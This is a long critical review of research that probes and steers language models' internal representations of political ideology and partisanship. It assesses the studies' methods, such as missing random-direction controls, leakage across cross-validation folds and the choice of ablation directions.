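Kim and colleagues don't report correlations within parties. They could calculate them without running the models again, because they already have a predicted and an actual score for every lawmaker. Even a solid correlation within parties would need a further check, like the country baseline for the world map. A model might associate a Democrat from West Virginia with moderation because of the state, even if it has no information about the person. Predicting the scores from party and state alone would show how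 much of the correlation this could explain.

None of their robustness checks can distinguish a model that places politicians on a scale from one that only sorts them by party. Linear probes did about as well as nonlinear ones, but a linear probe can also read a party label easily. In another check, they replaced every score with its cube, which keeps the order but changes the spacing, and R² in Llama-2 fell from 0.82 to 0.61. This drop doesn't show that the model follows the original spacing. A probe that detected only party would also do worse, because cubing spreads out the members of each party relative to the gap between the parties. For example, if two Democrats score −0.55 and −0.25 and two Republicans score 0.35 and 0.65, predicting each lawmaker's score as the party average gives an R² of 0.90. For the cubes of the same scores, party averages give an R² of 0.62.

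### Order within the parties

Some models clearly do know more about politicians than their party. Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, which they could study only through its answers, which of two senators was more conservative. They did this for all 5,151 pairs of senators in the 116th Congress. They then turned the results into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each senator a strength s and assumes that the chance of i "winning" against j is

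P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

ChatGPT's scale had a correlation with DW-NOMINATE of 0.967 over all senators, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Despite the high overall correlation, the two scales rank some senators very differently. Mitch McConnell is the second most conservative senator on ChatGPT's scale and 38th on DW-NOMINATE, and Chuck Grassley is 8th on ChatGPT's scale and 48th on DW-NOMINATE.

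DW-NOMINATE may not be the better guide in these cases. Wu and colleagues compared both scales with rankings that political activists made by judging pairs of senators. ChatGPT's scale predicted the activists' rankings better, both overall and within each party. Wu and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's scale reflects senators' public statements, for example about Donald Trump, which votes don't capture. A probe that correlates weakly with DW-NOMINATE within a party may therefore be tracking a different but sensible scale. Researchers would need to test it against a second measure, such as the activists' rankings.

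### News outlets

The strongest evidence that the probes find more than party labels comes from a test without politicians. Kim and colleagues took 400 popular US news outlets with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically balanced groups of analysts rate articles from left to right. They used a prompt of the same form, ending with the outlet's name and "reported that", and applied the probes they had trained on lawmakers without any further fitting. The average prediction of the best 32 heads had a Spearman correlation with the ratings of 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. (The appendix gives 0.765 for Llama-2.)

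These results make it unlikely that the probes only retrieve memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, because news outlets don't have any. They are also more impressive than they look next to the figures for Congress. The calculation above depends only on ranks, so a probe that split outlets perfectly into a left half and a right half, but ordered them randomly within each, would again score 0.75. A perfect split would be much harder for outlets than for members of Congress, since outlets have no party and many presumably sit close to the middle. A score of 0.80 therefore suggests that Llama-2 represents degrees of difference between outlets, not just two sides. It doesn't show that the model arranges outlets by ideology in a broad sense, because it could also arrange them by which party's voters read them.

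### Steering along the probe directions

To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, Kim and colleagues added them to the activations of the K most predictive heads at every token the model generated. They multiplied each head's probe weights by a strength α and by the standard deviation of that head's activations, so heads whose activations varied more were shifted further. A positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative α more liberal. They asked the models for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and climate change, and generated 1,134 short essays, one for each combination of model, issue, K (six values from 16 to 96) and α (seven values from −30 to 30). When α was beyond ±30, fewer than 40% of essays were coherent.

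GPT-4o rated the slant of every essay on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from three Democrats, three Republicans and four independents (intraclass correlation 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). With at least 64 heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 in Llama-2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and smaller but positive for free speech and trust in science.

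Kim and colleagues don't report a control with random directions. This matters less here than in most steering experiments, because pushing the activations in opposite directions moved the text in opposite political directions. General damage to the activations wouldn't do that, so the directions have a real effect on political content. They also worked on two events from after Llama-2's training data ends, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, once the prompt had described them neutrally. The correlations were 0.48 and 0.47, on 21 essays each. The model supported the nuclear law whether pushed left or right, but its reasons changed from helping the climate and marginalised communities to ending US dependence on Russia and China for energy.

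The most predictive heads were not always useful for steering. In Llama-2, interventions in layers 1 to 21 correlated with slant (0.54), but interventions in layers 22 to 32 did not (−0.02), even though one of the model's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26. Late heads may carry information about a politician that the model has already used, or a change made that late may have too few layers left to spread through.

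The average slant of the steered essays rose steadily with α, particularly in Llama-2, but this doesn't show that individual essays moved gradually along a left–right scale. The average would also rise if each essay simply became more likely to switch from a typical Democratic text to a typical Republican one. The full spread of ratings at each value of α would distinguish these possibilities. In one printed example, on same-sex marriage at α = 20, Llama-2 first wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. This reads more like a mix of typical Democratic and Republican positions than a moderate conservative view.

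Kim and colleagues also propose the probes as an auditing tool that could show, token by token, which perspective a model is adopting. In their examples, the probes mark a passage about the benefits of immigration as liberal and one about its problems as conservative. But an auditor couldn't use them to measure a model's overall lean. Across 90 unsteered essays per model, the average reading was on the conservative side of zero for all three models (0.14 for Mistral and about 0.05 for the others), whereas GPT-4o rated the unsteered statements in the steering experiment as somewhat liberal for all three.

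The prompts in the two experiments differed, which may explain part of this. The coding of the ratings is also unclear, since the scale runs from conservative to liberal in the appendix's rating prompt but from liberal to conservative in the results. A simpler explanation is that zero on the probe doesn't mean neutral. The researchers fitted the probes at the last token of one fixed prompt, and activations elsewhere in a text may be shifted in one direction for reasons unrelated to politics.

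### Politics or the politician's name?

Before the model begins its statement, its input contains little except a politician's name. The probe could therefore be detecting the perspective the model is about to write from, as Kim and colleagues suppose, or information the model learned about a well-known person. To test this, Nourji used a non-political prompt that asks the model to reverse the characters of a politician's name and output only the result. He trained new probes on these activations, again with DW-NOMINATE scores as the target. He also repeated the original experiment and extended it to the European Parliament.

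| Best head, Spearman correlation | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress, statement prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| 116th Congress, reverse the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, statement prompt | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Most of the signal remains when the task is to spell a name backwards. A model apparently retrieves information about a politician's position whenever it processes the name, even when the task doesn't require it. This undermines the idea that the original probes specifically detect an adopted perspective, because we would expect an excellent score with the statement prompt even if the heads merely carried facts about the person.

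But the control doesn't show what those facts are. Scores of 0.68 to 0.77 are close to the 0.75 that party alone would give, but rough knowledge of both party and ideology could also produce them. The model might not even recognise every politician. If one party has more women, or more members with Spanish surnames, a name alone is a clue to party. To narrow this down, Nourji suggests adding names of people who aren't politicians and controlling for party in the analysis.

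Scores were 0.08 to 0.20 higher with the political statement prompt than with the reversal prompt, perhaps because asking for a statement brings out more political information. The format could also explain the difference, because the statement prompt contains the name twice and ends just after it, whereas the reversal prompt ends where the model has to start spelling. A more direct test would be to apply the probes trained on the statement prompt, unchanged, to the reversal activations. If they still worked, the two prompts would share a direction as well as a kind of information.

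In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis supervised by Schein, Zhang (2026) accepts that the direction probably mixes ideology with party and with recognition of politicians. Zhang argues that this mixture is itself a finding, since the same direction also affects how models judge political statements, and proposes training probes on party manifestos to keep politicians out of the training data. Zhang also applied a probe trained on text to official portraits of 550 members of Congress, using Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images as well as text. The average reading for a portrait had a correlation of 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score, though Zhang notes that the model may have recognised some of the faces.

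### The European Parliament and other party systems

For the European Parliament, Nourji used 695 members from 15 countries who served between 1999 and 2004. Hix, Noury and Roland had computed scores for them by applying the NOMINATE method to the parliament's votes. The first dimension of these scores is again left–right, and the second is support for European integration.

Left–right position is decodable to some extent, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.67, but even the best is lower than the 0.75 that a probe would get by sorting members perfectly into a left half and a right half. If a parliament has k equal groups that don't overlap, a probe that puts every member in the right group, and the groups in the right order, scores 1 − 1/k², which is 0.89 for three groups and 0.96 for five. The models evidently can't place many of these politicians even roughly. The probes also fitted the members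 they were trained on better than new ones, by 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for Congress.

Probes for the US Congresses of the same period reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data isn't the main reason for the weaker European Parliament result. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English text, that much of the writing about them is in other languages, and that European left and right may not line up with the American axis. He can't tell these explanations apart. Comparing famous and obscure members from the same country would be a first step, because only the first explanation predicts a large difference between them.

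He also asked whether the same heads are informative about both legislatures. For each model, he ranked the heads by their score for Congress and by their score for the European Parliament. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88. Rankings from the name-reversal task had correlations of only 0.48 to 0.62 with these two, and correlations for rankings based on shuffled scores stayed below 0.25. Nourji takes this as evidence of a partly shared structure for political ideology.

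Those numbers are weaker evidence for sharing than they appear. The prompts for the two legislatures differ by only a few words, while the reversal prompt sets a different task, so the prompts could explain why the legislatures' rankings are more similar. Heads that bring in information about a named person, political or not, would also rank highly for both legislatures. Training probes to predict the same politicians' ages from the same prompts would test this. If the age rankings were also similar, the shared heads would be biographical and not political. Even then, a shared head needn't mean a shared left–right axis, because two probes on one head can have unrelated directions.

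Kim and colleagues tested whether the American directions also work in other countries. They applied the Llama-2 probes to 411 parties outside the United States, with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes parties' election programmes. The overall correlation was 0.53. It was 0.92 for New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 for Canada and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative for some other countries. Each country has only a few of the 411 parties, so its correlation could easily be high or low by chance. The prompt also named the party, and a name like "Conservative" or "Labour" already indicates its position.

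A single left–right axis may be the wrong target for many countries. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) studies how models vote on parliamentary motions, not their activations, but it places European parties on two axes from expert surveys, one economic and one socio-cultural. Parties' voting patterns alone could recover 81–97% of the variation in these positions. Probes could be trained to predict the same two scores from a model's activations. A model that had learned only the American left–right axis would probably yield nearly the same direction for both scores, and would misplace parties that favour redistribution but are culturally conservative.

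## Is there a partisan direction in political text?

A politician's name gives a model almost no text to process, so probes on lawmakers' names mainly test the information it stores about people. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for party affiliation in politicians' writing, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. She ran each tweet through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saved the last token's activation after every layer, and trained a logistic regression on each layer's activations to predict the party. Tam concludes that partisan bias is a geometric feature of the model that researchers can locate precisely and steer.

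### Reading party from a tweet

In layers 0 to 4 the cross-validated AUC is between 0.53 and 0.70. It rises to 0.89 by layer 13, passes 0.92 at layer 14, and changes little after that. For layer 18, where Tam later intervenes, the abstract gives 0.945, but the cross-validated figure is 0.935. The lower figure is the safer estimate, since the higher one apparently comes from scoring tweets the probe was trained on.

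Tam suggests that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface cues from individual words, but the low scores may have more to do with where she measured. Before attention has moved information between tokens, the activation at the last token contains only that token, which in many tweets is part of a link. The probe at layer 0 therefore couldn't use most of the words, even if they revealed the party. A classifier based on word frequencies could, and Wang and colleagues showed that such a baseline can do well on harmful prompts. Tam doesn't report one, so her AUC of 0.935 might mean that the model represents partisanship, or just that hashtags and opponents' names are still readable halfway through the network.

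When Tam asked the model outright for the author's party, it named the correct one 64.4% of the time. She attributes part of the gap to tweets with no partisan signal, such as the "Happy Festivus" Rand Paul posts every December. The model can only guess the party behind these tweets, which lowers its accuracy. A probe can give them a score near the middle, which barely lowers its AUC.

The argument is sound, but a rough calculation shows that it can't fully explain an AUC of 0.935 alongside an accuracy of 0.644. Suppose the parties have equal numbers of tweets, a share q of the tweets carries no signal, and the model is always right about the rest. Its accuracy is then 1 − q/2. Only pairs in which both tweets lack a signal lower the AUC, so it is 1 − q²/2. An accuracy of 0.644 gives a q of 0.71 and an AUC of 0.75, well below 0.935.

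The rest must have another cause. Llama may name one party too often, which would lower its accuracy but not an AUC. Or the probe may have learned, from thousands of labelled tweets, to use clues that Llama doesn't use when it answers. Tam could distinguish these explanations by comparing the probabilities Llama gives to "Republican" and "Democrat" for each tweet and computing an AUC from them.

### Do the folds separate authors?

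One such clue is who wrote the tweet. Tam used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the tweets, testing on the rest, and repeating until every tweet had been tested once. She doesn't mention keeping all of an author's tweets in the same fold. Congress has 535 voting members, so the average author probably has a few hundred tweets in the data. If Tam split the tweets at random, nearly every author in a test set also had tweets in the training set.

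A probe could then score well by recognising individual authors. Members of Congress write about their own states, thank the same colleagues and reuse the same hashtags. If the training tweets about Vermont dairy farms all come from Democrats, the probe can learn to label that subject Democratic. It would correctly classify the next tweet on the subject from the same office without having learned much about how Democrats in general write.

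Tam also reports that from layer 14 onwards, the probe directions from different folds have cosines of around 0.90 or higher. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because any two training sets in a five-fold split share three quarters of their tweets. Putting all of an author's tweets in the same fold would prevent authors seen in training from inflating the test results, and would require no new activations. The training sets would still overlap, so a fairer test of stability would compare probes trained on two halves of the data with no authors in common. A harder test would be to train on members who served before 2021 and test on newcomers.

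### One direction or several?

Tam also tried the difference in means between Republican and Democratic tweets, but its AUC at layer 18 is only 0.715. She takes the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 as a sign that the partisan representation has several dimensions, which a single axis through the two averages can't capture.

But the probe is also a single direction, so the comparison is between two single directions, one of which takes the noise into account. An example with two coordinates shows how much that can matter. Suppose the first coordinate rises with Republican content and also with how angry a tweet is, while the second rises with anger alone. The party averages are one unit apart on the first coordinate and equal on the second. Within each party both coordinates have a variance of 1 and, because anger affects both, a correlation of 0.9:

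Δμ = (1, 0), Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

If two bell-shaped groups have equal spread and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The difference in means uses only the first coordinate, where d is 1, so its AUC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

The best direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is proportional to (1, −0.9). It subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the anger. The parties are still one unit apart along this direction, but the variance is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The standard deviation is therefore 0.44, which gives a d of 2.29 and an AUC of 0.95.

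In this example the parties differ along only one axis, yet the gap between the two methods is about as large as the one Tam found. With a correlation of about 0.93, the example can reproduce her figures of 0.715 and 0.935. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the probe has far more coordinates to use for such corrections. Correlated noise alone could therefore explain her result. There may still be several partisan dimensions, but the gap is not evidence for them.

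The probe's success also isn't evidence for a single dimension. A linear classifier for two labels always returns one direction, however many the model uses. Tam acknowledges, when she turns to sparse autoencoders, that a trained probe can't distinguish one broad political feature from a sum of many narrower ones.

### The features behind the direction

Tam trained her own SAEs on the tweets' activations, each with 32,768 features. The usual sparsity penalty failed, leaving more than 27,000 features active on the average tweet, so she switched to a version that keeps only the 64 strongest. A probe on these features at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe on the raw activations. By the last layer the difference had almost disappeared. She infers that partisanship is spread over many directions in earlier layers and fewer in later ones.

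She then ranked the features by their weight in the party classifier and read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the top features. Five of the top ten looked like recognisable political content. For example, all 30 tweets for feature 9036 were Republican attacks on the administration over subjects such as the tax authority and immigration enforcement, and all 30 for feature 19268 were Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy. The other five were harder to interpret. Feature 7612 responded to hostile rhetoric from both parties, with its 30 tweets split 16 to 14 between them.

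Tam selected these features for their weight in a classifier that predicts party, which makes a split of 30 to 0 less surprising. The themes the tweets share are better evidence, but 30 tweets can give a misleading picture of a feature. Her later work describes feature 12677 as social-justice advocacy on abortion and guns. On a set of test prompts, the feature responded to abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also to healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

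Feature 9036 also suggests that the labels are ambiguous. Opposition parties attack the administration, so a direction that contains this feature may partly represent opposition to whoever is president. The tweets cover Donald Trump's first term and the first two years of Joe Biden's presidency. If a probe trained on tweets from one presidency did much worse on tweets from the other, it would have learned something about who was in power as well as party.

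Party labels can't show whether the direction ranks members of the same party by how partisan they are. Tam prefers tweets to voting scores because votes carry no information about how partisans talk. But she could average the probe's readings over each legislator's tweets and correlate the averages with DW-NOMINATE voting scores, separately for Democrats and Republicans. A clear correlation within each party would suggest that the direction represents degrees of partisanship.

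### Steering the tweets' direction

Tam used the probe's direction at layer 18 to change what the model writes. The last layer had the highest AUC, but a change there would have had no later layers to spread through. She gave the model 150 prompts on contested issues, most of them unfinished sentences, and either ablated the direction or pushed the activations left or right along it by 15–30% of their length. Five of the prompts appear with their continuations, which run roughly as follows:

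| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | give every American fair and comprehensive cover | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | raise earnings for 41 million workers | cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | be reckless, according to a Democratic senator | raise costs for people with existing conditions |
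| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a grave threat to democracy, according to Barack Obama | a power grab by Trump, though a court of 13 would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | a champion of the working class | the radical left |

Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, and sorts them into three patterns. In some cases, such as Medicare, the stance of the text reverses. In others, the register changes but the stance doesn't. Both continuations about Obamacare oppose repeal, but one quotes a politician and the other cites medical charities. Tam worries most about the third pattern, invention. The rightward text on Medicare attributes a quotation to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, and she found no source for it or for the words about the court attributed to Obama.

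In the table, the steering is less predictable than that. Only the continuations on Medicare, the minimum wage and Sanders clearly shift in the expected direction. Steering the model right didn't make it favour repealing Obamacare. On the Supreme Court, the leftward text opposes adding justices, an idea supported mostly by Democrats. The rightward text blames Trump and then defends the legality of adding them.

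Tam also steered answers to questions that don't mention politics. When she asked where in the United States to move, the leftward answer listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and the rightward answer listed cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha. But when she asked about the biggest challenge facing young people, the rightward answer included affordable housing and a living wage, which are not typical Republican themes. Answers about cars and home energy showed no partisan change. She concludes that the direction affects answers only on culturally loaded subjects, which is plausible, but five examples are too few to establish it.

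Tam doesn't rate the texts from all 150 prompts or count how many moved as expected. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such ratings partly made up for the lack of a control with random directions. Tam doesn't report such a control either.

The invented quotations especially need a control. Ablation, which adds no push towards either party, also produced a false byline, crediting Jonathan Turley with an opinion article on the Supreme Court. A model may start imitating news articles and their sources whenever someone disturbs its activations, or because a prompt reads like the start of an article. The printed comparison doesn't include the model's unsteered text, so readers can't tell which. The choice of speakers does often fit the direction of the push, but random pushes of the same length would show how often a conservative speaker turns up by chance.

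### Ablations that leave a lean

Ablating the direction did not always give neutral text, which suggests that the direction does not carry all of the model's partisanship. The ablated text on Sanders was a plain biographical description, but the one on Medicare for All called it "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative framing. Tam found that other ablated texts still leaned left. She suggests that a general leftward lean may be spread through the model's weights, that partisanship may have more than one dimension, or that later layers may restore the signal from copies elsewhere.

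The choice of direction could also be responsible. Tam ablated the direction that detects party best, which in the example with anger is (1, −0.9). Removing it turns a party difference of (1, 0) into (0.45, 0.50), which is two thirds as long as the original, and a new classifier could separate the parties with an AUC of 0.63. Because the parties differ along only one axis in this example, removing the difference in means would leave a linear classifier unable to separate them. The difference in means is therefore the better direction to ablate here, although it detects party less well.

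Steering to the right along (1, −0.9) also has the side effect of lowering the coordinate for anger. If party behaves like the concepts that Sadeghi and Becker tested, steering would work better along the difference in means, even though its AUC is only 0.715. Tam doesn't report steering along that direction.

### The same direction in a neutral model

In a follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) acknowledges that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where she expected the opposite. To find out whether the direction from the tweets or the model's training caused this, she compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model. The base model has learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version has also had alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behavioural norms. Tam gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, on subjects from abortion to cooking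 steak, and projected their layer-18 activations onto that direction.

The base model often continued in a partisan voice. For example, it completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by praising free enterprise and limited government as the organisation might. The Instruct model described the Foundation from outside and listed its positions. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's stayed between −0.01 and 0.39. Tam concludes that alignment training compresses the partisan signal without removing it, but she warns against treating the base model's scores as partisan because she fitted the probe to the Instruct model.

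Even in the Instruct model, the scores are hard to interpret. Positive scores are supposed to mean Republican, and almost all 84 prompts scored above zero. The prompts led to balanced text, yet they averaged 0.169, compared with 0.080 for Republican tweets. An auditor who took the probe's zero as neutral would therefore badly misjudge this model. The probes that Kim and colleagues trained on names had a similar problem.

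Tam traces most of the 0.169 to the fixed offset that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, which contributes 0.114 by itself. She attributes this to where congressional tweets fall on the axis. But Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, so the average over all tweets can't be as high as 0.114. Perhaps she centred the tweet scores but not the prompt scores, or perhaps the offset the SAE learned is not the average tweet. If centring is the cause, the prompts are much closer to neutral than they appear.

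Most of what the features add comes from feature 32143, which responds to numbered lists, citations and a formal, investigative tone. Republicans had posted 18 of its 20 tweets. Tam sensibly interprets it as detecting a format that happened to be more common among Republicans in this dataset, not as a political feature. It also shows how a probe trained on party labels can learn a difference in style.

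None of the five readable features was active in the Instruct model on any prompt, though some were active in the base model. Tam then steered both models along five features, two for policy and three for style, on 12 prompts. When steered along feature 9036, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the Instruct model described them neutrally. She infers from this that alignment training cuts the causal pathway from the partisan direction to the output.

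"Severs" is too strong, since her earlier experiments changed the same Instruct model's text by pushing along the whole direction. In the new experiments, pushing along single features did not change it, even when the pushes were large. At full strength, feature 9036 shifted the score by 1.46, nearly nine times the distance between the average Republican and the average Democratic tweet. The only control in this experiment was the full probe direction, which shifted the score by 12. Testing random directions would have shown whether the Instruct model is less affected by political pushes in particular or by pushes in any direction.

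The prompt format may also explain part of the difference between the models. The Instruct model tends to restart the sentence it was given, which suggests that Tam used its chat template. If she took activations at the last token, she would have measured the base model at a word like "promotes" and the Instruct model at a template token that is the same for every prompt. Activations at identical tokens would have more similar scores and share more features. Running both models without a template would test this.

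### Four axes in place of one

A party label covers positions on taxes, borders, abortion and other issues, and in Congress a member's position on one usually predicts their positions on the others. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left–right axis mixes opinions that a person or party can hold separately. Their example is France's National Front, which many people call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies.

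The team took four dimensions from 8values, an online political quiz, each with a left and a right end. The economic dimension runs from equality to market, the diplomatic one from globe to nation, the civil one from liberty to authority, and the social one from progress to tradition. They collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a site that compares news coverage, and had GPT-4o comment on each headline from both ends of a dimension, which produced about 10,000 statements.

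They then computed a direction for each dimension at every layer of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods. The first two were the difference in means and a logistic-regression probe. The third, which they call RepE, subtracts one activation from the other for each pair of opposing statements and finds the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best layer on new statements from the same source.

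| Difference in means / RepE / probe | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.58 / 0.97 |
| Diplomatic | 0.98 / 0.83 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.55 / 0.98 |
| Civil | 0.87 / 0.79 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.53 / 0.90 |
| Society | 0.87 / 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.52 / 0.95 |

Averaged over the four dimensions, the probes were 92–96% accurate in all eight models, while RepE's accuracy was close to chance in several. Hu and colleagues attribute this to RepE being unsupervised, but the scoring probably contributed. The probe learns a cut-off between left and right, whereas the other two methods classify a statement by whether its projection is above or below zero. If every statement falls on the same side of zero, the accuracy is 50% even when left and right are perfectly separated. Reporting AUC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

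The civil dimension had the lowest probe accuracy in all eight models, perhaps because of its labels. The labels mark liberty as left and authority as right, and the topics include guns. In American debates about guns, however, the right usually appeals to liberty and the left calls for regulation. A model trained on a lot of American news may therefore associate a statement labeled "left" with Republicans.

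### Are the four directions separate?

To test whether the dimensions are distinct, Hu and colleagues compared their directions. The RepE directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama3-8B and −0.17 at layer 28. They interpret this as confusion between left and right in early layers that the model resolves in later ones.

The terms that define economic equality include regulation and a planned economy, and those that define civil authority include regulation and centralisation. Both sets involve more state control, so similar representations of the two would reflect a real overlap and need not be a mistake. At layer 8, the directions could also reflect shared vocabulary.

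A low correlation in late layers is weak evidence of separation too. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so noise in the estimates pulls correlations towards zero. Two directions at right angles can also detect the same thing if the model stores it in more than one place. Testing each probe on statements from the other political dimensions would be more informative. If the economic directions are separate, a probe for them should classify statements about taxes very well and statements about abortion poorly.

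Hu and colleagues' main evidence that four dimensions are better than one comes from comparing their four specialised probes with a probe trained on a single left–right axis. They tested them on new statements based on the 8values quiz and on a bias-rating exercise from AllSides. The four specialised probes stayed accurate, while the single-axis probe did worse than it had on the original kind of statement, where its performance was decent.

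However, they also evaluated each specialised probe on the whole new dataset, not only on its own dimension. If a probe trained only on economic statements also separates left from right on religion or immigration, it has learned something general, and the four directions are less separate than they must be for the argument to hold. The statements in the dataset are also not very new, because the dimension definitions came from 8values and the headlines from AllSides.

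The team's method of generating the training statements could produce a general signal by itself. They told GPT-4o to pretend to be an assistant that has a given political leaning and especially supports one concept, such as equality. Every left-leaning statement therefore comes from a left-leaning persona, whichever dimension it belongs to. Asking GPT-4o only to support the concept, without mentioning left or right, would have been a cleaner way to separate the dimensions.

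The steering experiments don't settle the question, because Hu and colleagues present them as examples without scores. They changed layers 15 to 25 of Mistral-7B and asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Steering left produced an answer that cast doubt on its legitimacy, and steering right produced an enthusiastic one. When the strength was raised from 2 to 2.5, the right-steered answer became a string of repeated phrases. On a proposal to tax the rich more, steering right made "negative" a likely next word in the middle layers, but in the last two layers the most likely word became "subject", as in an answer that the question is subjective. Some topics, such as healthcare, were hard to steer. The examples don't test whether steering along the economic direction leaves a model's answers on abortion unchanged, as separate axes would predict.

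Other steering work suggests that results on one political measure do not always carry over to another. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, steering models along directions for emotions produced a bias on concrete policy questions but not in partisan identity. The same study extracted a direction for the contrast between judging acts by rules and by consequences. In Mistral-7B, steering along this direction shifted answers to moral dilemmas as predicted but had no such effect on either of two political tests. Zhang found that directions for ideology transferred well to detecting biased text but less well to simulating votes, and suggests that models hold ideology in several partly separate structures.

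Texts by people who are left-wing on economics and right-wing on culture would be a better test than congressional tweets of whether a model has one left–right axis or two. A model with two axes could place such texts on the left for economics and on the right for culture, while a model with one would have to place them somewhere in the middle.

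## Does changing these representations change what the model says?

Kim and colleagues shifted a model's essays politically left and right by intervening on its attention heads, and Tam changed a model's continuations using a direction derived from tweets. Neither compared the results with those of a random intervention. To conclude that a model uses a located representation, researchers need to show that the effect grows with the strength of the intervention and that a random intervention of the same strength doesn't produce it. They also need to check that the intervention preserves the model's other abilities and that the effect appears in tasks other than the one used to find the direction.

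### What an intervention has to show

If a direction works as a scale inside the model, a small push along it should change the output a little, a larger push should change it more, and a push the other way should have the opposite effect. Averages can hide exceptions to this pattern. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven changed behaviour as intended on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering studies should therefore report how many outputs changed as intended, as well as the average change.

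An effect can also look graded partly because of how the layer was chosen. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers along directions for moral values at the layer that best meets a dose–response criterion. This is a sensible way to pick a layer, but it favors layers where the effect happens to look graded on the prompts used, so the effect needs to be checked on other prompts.

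A random control has to match the real push in length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which changes the language a model writes in, draws a random vector r of length 1 and scales it like the real direction d:

real push: h′ = h + αΔd

random push: h′ = h + αΔr

Here Δ is the average distance between the two languages along d. Since r is almost at right angles to d, the random push disturbs the activation just as much but hardly moves it along d.

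Steering a model in a random direction sometimes has no effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards using analogies, which raised its main score to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the open model OLMo on a narrative task, a random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one.

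A shift of that size can change the conclusion. At the lower strength, pushing up along the probe's direction gave a rate 23.7 points above the random control, and pushing down gave one 17.8 points below it. Measured against no steering, the same results become +17.1 and −24.4. Pushing down therefore looks more effective against one baseline and less effective against the other. (The experiment used only one random direction, so another might have given a different baseline.)

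Checking whether steering damages a model's other abilities requires tests unrelated to the concept. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used features to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more safe prompts, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. It never refused a question on those tests, so refusals can't explain the lower scores.

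Lastly, the effect must carry over to other tasks and formats. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) extracted a direction from multiple-choice questions in which, for example, A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". It then reassigned the letters and steered with the same direction. On NormBank, a dataset of social norms, steering shifted answers towards the original letter more than the original meaning under all five reassignments. A study that kept the letters fixed would have reported successful steering towards a social norm.

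*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) proposes testing claims about attention heads by moving a head's activation into a matched prompt that requires a different computation. If the head holds the state that researchers attribute to it, the answer should shift towards the original computation more than it does in matched controls. As the title indicates, a head can fail this test even if removing it damages the behaviour, a probe can decode the task from it, and restoring it repairs the damage.

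A good probe doesn't guarantee that steering will change what the model says. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether Gemma distinguishes losses someone has already taken from losses that exist only on paper. A direction for this distinction generalised to new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no relationship between steering success and the distance between positive and negative examples (R² = 0.002), but Braun and colleagues found that better-separated datasets were easier to steer. These two results may be compatible, because the averages of two groups can be far apart while the groups still overlap.

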